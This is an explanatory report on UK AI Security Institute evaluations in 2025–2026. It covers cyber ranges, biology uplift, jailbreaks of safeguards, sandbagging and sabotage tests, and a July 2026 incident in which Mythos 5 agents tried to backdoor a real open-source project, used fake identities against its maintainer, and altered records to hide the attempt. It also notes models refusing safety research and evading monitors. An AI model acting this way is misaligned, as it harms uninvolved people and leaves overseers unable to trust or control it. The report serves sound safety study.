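UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute revised that estimate within a few months. In February 2026 it calculated that task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, compared with almost three times at the old rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and the institute could not tell whether this was the start of a faster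 trend.

According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI's February estimate required success 80% of the time instead of 50%, and allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The stricter requirement doesn't explain the faster doubling, because the earlier estimate was eight months at both success rates. The low token limit may have hidden some of the newer models' ability. A bigger weakness is that experts estimated the task lengths, so an error in judging the longest tasks would change the trend.

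Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for the same jump in other data. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. UK AISI rated the two models as about equal, so the two groups agree that there was a jump but disagree on how far OpenAI had kept up. Most of Epoch's benchmarks measure how well a model can write code that exploits a weakness, which is only one part of an attack.

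### Whole attacks on practice networks

Models were still far from completing whole attacks in 2025. The Trends Report gives results for the first three of nine stages in one cyber range. Models were improving at the easiest of the three but rarely completed the other two, even though the institute tested each stage separately.

In 2026 UK AISI reported results on a test range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have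 produced more successes.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. If that is right, a company can't prevent a model from becoming good at hacking just by not training it to hack.

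Mythos Preview had failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May a newer version of the model finished both ranges, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Range | Model | Reported | Complete solutions |
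|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
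| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six solutions on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Both ranges were easy targets in some ways. The testers had built weaknesses into them, nobody was defending them, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

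### Zero Energy

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and the testers did not deliberately build a route through it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help.

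GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in the testers' systems cut short a twelfth. A perfect score on 12 runs leaves some doubt about a model's true success rate, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. UK AISI acknowledged that more time or better prompting might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

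The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a median cost per solution of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Several headlines used the figures for the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Designing and securing a network is a different job from breaking into it, so it was misleading for some coverage to compare those five hours with the five months UK AISI had spent building the range.

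The models' methods seem to have surprised UK AISI most. The models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. This is probably more important than the perfect scores. A model that only repeats known attacks is less dangerous to a company that has fixed every known weakness, and Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices.

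There are four main reasons for caution:

- The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public version of either model.
- Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. The test therefore can't show whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access once people were looking for it.
- The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in.
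- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had intended, although they still had no passwords.

The last of these gave the models a head start, putting them in the position of an attacker who already has access to the network. The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access. These results are therefore good evidence that models can take over a network once inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

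UK AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. It also says the results support OpenAI's decision to place GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. The institute plans to test other companies' models on the range but hasn't yet done so, so these results don't show whether OpenAI is ahead.

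### Biology and chemistry

For the Trends Report, UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. The questions covered subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs.

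This means the best model scored about 61%, which is 60% more than 38%. It still missed more than a third of the marks, although experts got most of the same questions wrong. UK AISI had deliberately made the questions difficult. Most scientists also specialise in a narrow field, so a broad exam favours a model that has read about every field.

The institute found that models had a bigger lead over experts in *troubleshooting*, or working out why an experiment has failed. The best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44%. By late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could beat the experts at this. In mid-2025 models also began to outperform experts on questions that included photographs like those a beginner might take in a laboratory. This removes some of the protection that came from beginners not knowing how to describe what had gone wrong.

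Models were less reliable at longer tasks. From late 2024 they could write workable instructions for some complex experiments, and laboratory staff confirmed some of these by trying them. But when UK AISI asked agents to design pieces of DNA on a computer, the agents often failed to assemble the parts correctly, though they could find them in online databases. In 2025, at least, an expert still had to complete some of the work.

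In one of its studies, UK AISI also had people with no scientific background write instructions for a virology experiment using either a frontier model or only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, with a 95% range from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have, a success rate 2.7 times as high rather than 4.7.

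A successful experiment takes much more than a feasible plan. In other internal studies, beginners with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This may only be because determined people both asked more questions and worked harder. The Trends Report also gives no success rates for these studies, so readers can't judge how much the model helped. The omission matters because these studies came closer than any other biology tests to measuring what governments worry about.

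The two biology studies that UK AISI published in October 2026 are about specialised AI tools, such as models of proteins. Some developers limit such tools to approved researchers, an arrangement called managed access. In one study, UK AISI tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild a published tool from limited information. If they can, an outsider may be able to get around managed access without stealing anything.

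The other study looked at removing dangerous material from the data used to train open-weight protein models. Filtering was effective and did little damage to the models' harmless abilities, but its effect might not last if somebody retrained them. That is a serious limitation for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

Neither study updates the comparison with experts, so the public evidence on general-purpose models and biology is about a year old. UK AISI reasonably withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, but it could publish an overall score for newer models without revealing any questions, as it did in 2025.

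### How long safeguards hold

By December 2025, UK AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts found a *universal jailbreak* for each one, an attack that works across many harmful requests. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

In some cases, experts needed longer to defeat the safeguards of newer systems. The Trends Report compares two leading systems released six months apart. Defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The attack on the first system was already public, but the experts had to invent the one they used on the second. UK AISI expected a beginner to need far longer.

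The comparison covers only two unnamed systems, and biology is one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. UK AISI usually found safeguards on other subjects much easier to defeat. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without any attack. Simple methods that anyone could find defeated the safeguards on some recent models, while specialists needed many hours to defeat those on others.

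More capable models were not reliably safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute thinks safeguards depend mainly on how much effort a company puts into them. This is fairly encouraging, because a company would be able to improve its safeguards without waiting for a better model.

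In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that could produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. This makes the time an expert needs to break a system a less useful measure of its safety. Needing seven hours of a specialist's time is an obstacle for most criminals, but less of one if software can do the work. Defenders can also run the same kind of attack on their own safeguards before attackers do.

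How long it takes to break a model's safeguards matters little for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove them. When UK AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on hacking in 2026, the models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests.

### Do models work against their users?

UK AISI also tests whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Companies increasingly use AI agents for that research, so a model that sabotaged it could make later models less safe without anyone knowing. The testers give a model research tasks like those it might do inside an AI company and check whether it sabotages the work.

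In November 2025 UK AISI published results for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It found no confirmed sabotage, although Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. A refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher can see it. The institute updated the method for newer models in April 2026.

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks* in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail. UK AISI had already seen unauthorised behaviour towards real people and organisations during its cyber testing that summer, so the concern was not only theoretical.

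The Trends Report also covers sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Models could sandbag when testers told them to, sometimes subtly enough to escape detection. To see whether they also did it unprompted, UK AISI used another model to search more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case of a model writing that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently.

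This search found no written plans to sandbag, but it could only find sandbagging that a model wrote about. UK AISI later found that models often don't mention cheating in their written reasoning, so the result is only mildly reassuring. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Models have also become better at the skills they would need to copy themselves and keep running without permission. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. They were best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. In the real world, a model would have to complete every step in sequence undetected, and UK AISI thought in 2025 that current models were unlikely to manage it.

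### Effects on users

Some of UK AISI's largest studies look at how models affect ordinary people. In experiments on political persuasion, people gave their opinions on an issue before and after talking to a model. Larger models changed opinions more, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. Small open-weight models trained this way could be about as persuasive as much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

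Chatbots that persuade people in experiments don't necessarily leave the public misinformed. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then ran an experiment comparing chatbots with ordinary internet search, and both improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. This result is compatible with the persuasion studies because people in this experiment were looking for information, while the models in those studies were used to try to change people's minds.

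Another survey, of 2,028 people, found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year and 4% did so every day. The Trends Report's summary rounds the 33% up to "over a third". During one outage of an AI companion service, posts on its users' forum rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many people described withdrawal symptoms. People who post on such a forum are probably unusually attached to their companions, so their posts are not a good guide to how the average user feels.

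### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models usually match the best closed models some months after the closed models come out. The Trends Report used outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months. The four-month figure came from a mix of popular benchmarks and the eight-month figure from METR's tests of long tasks. Developers of open-weight models may optimise them for the popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

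In July 2026 UK AISI published its own cyber measurements. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on the set of 70 short tasks and on cyber ranges. Each model had five attempts at every short task and ten at The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Nearest closed model | Time behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
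| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The institute estimates that, overall, the two models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This understates DeepSeek's lag, because on The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier when it was released. The gap has narrowed more clearly on short tasks than on whole attacks.

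Their lower price makes the open-weight models more attractive to attackers. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs would help a criminal who wanted to try the same simple attack on many companies, but they would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

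UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar ability becomes available without safeguards. How much time they have is uncertain, because the two Chinese models matched closed models from before the jump in April 2026. The institute warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers would repeat that jump as quickly.

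### The American reports on Chinese models

The US center has compared Chinese models with American ones since 2025. That September, the center, then called CAISI, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

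Critics can reasonably object that such reports serve American trade interests. The center's duties include judging who leads the international AI competition, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The center's recent published assessments of single models have all covered Chinese models.

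The results on cost depend heavily on which models and tasks are compared. The American report found that one of OpenAI's smaller models was 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. UK AISI later found that on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Both findings can be correct, but neither alone shows whether American or Chinese AI is cheaper in general.

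British results support the main American finding, that the Chinese models are behind in ability. UK AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities. The two governments' joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 found that the model also trailed the leading closed American models. Britain is an American ally but has much less commercial interest in who wins. The objection is therefore stronger against the choice of models and the way officials present the results than against the finding itself.

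Anyone with enough computing power can download the open-weight models and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. The center's 2025 comparison also used private benchmarks, and UK AISI keeps many of its own tasks secret, so outsiders can check only the reported method for those tests. UK AISI reports the number and difficulty of its tasks, the number of attempts and the token limits, which was enough to reveal the problem with its estimate for DeepSeek. The results on political narratives are harder to assess without the full list of questions, because the question writers had to decide what counted as misleading.

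### What has happened outside the tests

None of these tests measures harm in the real world. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing repairs at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. If models had made attackers much more effective, one might have expected a wave of successful attacks soon after April. In early November the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had by then repaired more than 1,000 weaknesses in its core software in one month. Experts had still seen no matching rise in attackers exploiting such weaknesses.

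Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. This is consistent with the earlier reports if attackers were mostly using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if the evidence took time to arrive. Martin (2026) explained in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors using AI agents with hacking tools originally made for defensive testing. They had combined these tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

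The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In Zero Energy, by contrast, UK AISI saw original research. The price and ability of open-weight models may predict harm over the next few months better than the best score on the hardest range.

But attackers may not have had models like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards for long enough, if at all. On the day UK AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants them to reassess their defences now. That seems sensible even though the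 test had no human defenders, because many real companies have nobody watching their networks at night either.

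## The July 2026 incident and the security of testing

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The actions occurred in 10 of the test's 122 runs. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it had never before seen a model act so independently and deceptively in the real world without specific prompting.

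### What the agents did

The test compared a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives these figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, but that rate is hard to generalise because the runs were not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort.

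In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a real open-source project. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for AI coding tools. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

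### The conditions UK AISI chose

As it usually did in cyber tests, UK AISI had given the agents open internet access, which let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse (cyber classifiers) to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common in tests of frontier models.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, citing the technical report, said the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. UK AISI explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as people intend, needed such instructions. The exercise apparently had a list of excluded targets, since Mythos 5 later referred to one, but no such list could name every uninvolved party on the internet.

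UK AISI also made an error in the task prompt for some runs, which made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. An apparently impossible task probably encourages rule-breaking, but this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

The institute had reasons to reconsider these conditions earlier. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had reported publicly that agents tried to cheat in all its cyber evaluations, some by searching the internet for solutions. In August 2025, UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* had already warned that more capable models are harder to test safely. The institute had worked on that problem, for example by building a benchmark in March 2026 to test whether agents can break out of a sandbox. But in July UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to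 the internet, so they did not need to break out. It admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough.

### Detection and shutdown

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day they disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law.

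Before publishing its account in early August, the institute also told GitHub, which hosted the project. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had interacted with. UK AISI contacted other affected parties.

The one-hour response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. UK AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and the general security system detected only the unusual traffic. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the testers might not have discovered the attack until they read the transcripts.

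The finding of no harm also depended partly on luck. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier had prevented it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute turned to its old transcripts, which contain close to four million messages, to look for similar behaviour it might have missed.

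### The pause and the new controls

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them:

- **Internet access.** Staff must justify giving agents access instead of allowing it by default, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
- **Monitoring.** A system watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of scope.
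- **Test design.** Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluation that week. The pause had lasted about two months but had not stopped all testing. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, presumably without the kinds of test it had paused.

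The institute also planned an outside review by METR. The two were still settling its scope in August, and by late October UK AISI was sharing the transcripts. METR is not a complete outsider, because it worked for the Taskforce in 2023, but it has relevant experience. In the summer of 2026, it investigated a similar incident at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

Testers also have to keep human attackers out. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to its account for running public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

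### Why Mythos 5 attacked a real person

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as part of the exercise. UK AISI wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 October, describes experiments that returned the model to the point just before it submitted the malicious code.

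An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can hold only a limited amount of text. The researchers took the summary from that moment and inserted as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether the attack would harm a real person.

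With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 statements in its summary, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

UK AISI found those three runs concerning, but the other 22 are at least as useful to testers. A direct prohibition stopped the attack almost nine times out of ten, whereas evidence that the target was real did not stop it. Including a prohibition in the original instructions might therefore have prevented much of the incident, but it would not have been a reliable safeguard. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

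When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, even though Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

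Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. This is a hypothesis, because they did not have the details of Anthropic's training. Inattention may explain part of the gap between the model's answers and its actions, since a direct question makes a model consider something it might otherwise have ignored. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

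*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic did its own analysis and also judged the behaviour severe. The two teams discussed their findings with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked entirely separately.

To find out whether other models behaved the same way, Järviniemi and colleagues also used 100 simulated cyber challenges. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

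| Model | Runs | Share with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low rates are only partly reassuring. Anthropic's newer models more often recognised that they were in a test of alignment, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-5.5 usually stopped because of practical obstacles, not because it considered the attack wrong, so it might go further where attacking was easier. GPT-6 Astra's high rate may also not predict how it would act on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

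### Other incidents and new guidance

Several companies had similar incidents in 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Meta and Google later reported incidents of their own. Anthropic found four, all in tests where Claude had been told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it. Claude's belief that it was in a simulation is therefore easier to excuse than in the British case.

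Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected the companies' disclosures were a stunt to show off their models. UK AISI's account makes this less plausible, because the institute has no model to sell and admitted several mistakes.

The US center has since published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It was already working on incidents before July. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, covers the part of Trump's AI Action Plan that assigns this work to NIST, including the center. The plan aimed to limit the damage to critical services when AI systems fail. The new guidance on training and evaluation extends the work to models that may not have reached any customers yet, which makes sense after a summer in which so many incidents began in tests. The Australian government has also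 issued guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

### Did the test create the danger?

One reading of the incident is that public testers create the risk they study. UK AISI connected the agents to the internet, removed filters and in some runs gave them a task that seemed impossible within the rules. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. UK AISI accepted that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree" and pointed out that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested.

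The opposite reading is that the test revealed behaviour that would otherwise have appeared after release. That can't be strictly true of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already deployed to invited partners in June. However, this early deployment weakens the argument that the test conditions were artificial, because the partners use Mythos 5 for defensive security work, where an agent may also have a hard task and an internet connection. According to iTnews, they receive it without the safety classifiers that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, a related model that is more widely available. Still, UK AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and its experiments covered only cyber challenges.

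Both readings are partly right. The conditions gave the agents the opportunity, but they do not explain why Mythos 5 took it so much more often than the other models. The stronger criticism is that UK AISI could have discovered this without involving real people, by running its later simulations first. Those simulations produced far more evidence and endangered no one. But hardly anyone had expected such elaborate deception, so the institute might not have known what to simulate.

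The incident also makes it harder to argue for a law requiring companies to submit models for testing. Afterwards Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law that made companies hand over powerful models with their safeguards off would also have to make testers keep those models under control. Weak security would give companies, or a government like the one that restricted UK AISI's access that autumn, a good reason to withhold models.

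### What tighter controls cost

Real attackers can use the whole internet, so a test that restricts internet access may underestimate what a model could do for them. Testers can supply approved tools or local copies of websites, but they have to guess what an agent will need. A monitor that stops a run after a false alarm leaves the testers without a result.

Simulating the internet avoids endangering outsiders, but models may notice the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did, and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of one.

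Monitoring has a related weakness. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. Testers therefore need limits that work whatever the model believes, as UK AISI (2026) concluded in October.

Explicit rules also make a test less informative. If testers forbid an agent to contact strangers, they learn less about what it would do for a user who forgot to set that rule. The best compromise is probably to measure hacking ability under strict rules and network controls, and to study how models behave without such rules only in simulations. Both kinds of test would lose some realism, but strangers who maintain free software should not have to bear the risk of more realistic ones.

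## Research agendas beyond testing

UK AISI also studies questions that testing a single model cannot answer, such as how a company could stop an AI agent from sabotaging its work, or how far chatbots can change people's political views. Measuring a danger does not reduce it, and in March 2025 UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warned that models' abilities were quickly outgrowing the means of containing them. The American center mostly researches measurement methods and standards.

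### The British agenda

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, explains how the institute chooses its subjects. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also favours solutions that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver. The agenda lists six areas of risk:

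- cyber misuse;
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone make a weapon (the agenda withholds the details);
- criminal misuse, such as fraud;
- autonomous systems that escape control or do harm without human oversight;
- societal resilience, or how well the country copes as AI spreads;
- human influence, which covers persuasion, deception and emotional attachment.

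Two more teams work on measurement itself, and three look for solutions.

Some of this research, such as the work on crime, was at an early stage. Staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing. They gave several models many rewordings of each request and used another model to grade the answers. This measured whether a model would help, but not whether its help would make the crime more likely to succeed. The institute planned uplift studies to measure that.

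Most of what the institute has added since then extends the agenda. UK AISI's *Blog* lists a study of *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and a benchmark for whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. A pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit measured how much AI speeds up common office tasks. The largest new subject is probably oversight. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee as they improve, and by December it had evidence that oversight was already getting harder.

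### Safety cases

A test score does not show that a system is safe. A safety case, such as the template covering cyberattacks, is a structured argument that explains why the score should be reassuring. Hazardous industries such as nuclear power have long relied on safety cases.

UK AISI has sketched one for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and could leak its secrets. In simplified form, it goes like this:

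| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not leak secret data while it works at the company |
| Argument | The company's controls would stop the agent even if it tried to leak data |
| Evidence | A red team made the agent try, in a copy of the company's systems, and the controls stopped every attempt |

The argument holds only if the red team got the agent to use its full skill, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company is cautious when it extends the test results to real use.

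The evidence also has to be strong enough for the claim. Suppose the controls stopped all 200 attempts in the test. The true rate of successful leaks could still be as high as 1.5%, so if the agent made 100 real attempts, one or two might succeed. A company might accept that risk for a password it can change, but not for the weights of its best model.

A developer writing its own safety case can leave out a risk, and a tidy argument may persuade people more than it should. But critics can see which step of the argument to dispute, which is harder when a company only gives a general assurance that it has tested its model thoroughly.

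### Control and alignment

UK AISI also uses safety cases to decide what to research. Its alignment team drafts a safety case for a promising method, looks for steps that nobody can yet justify, and tries to turn them into well-defined problems for specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science. UK AISI described this plan the day after it published the agenda, and wrote that no known technical method would remain reliable for AI more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI).

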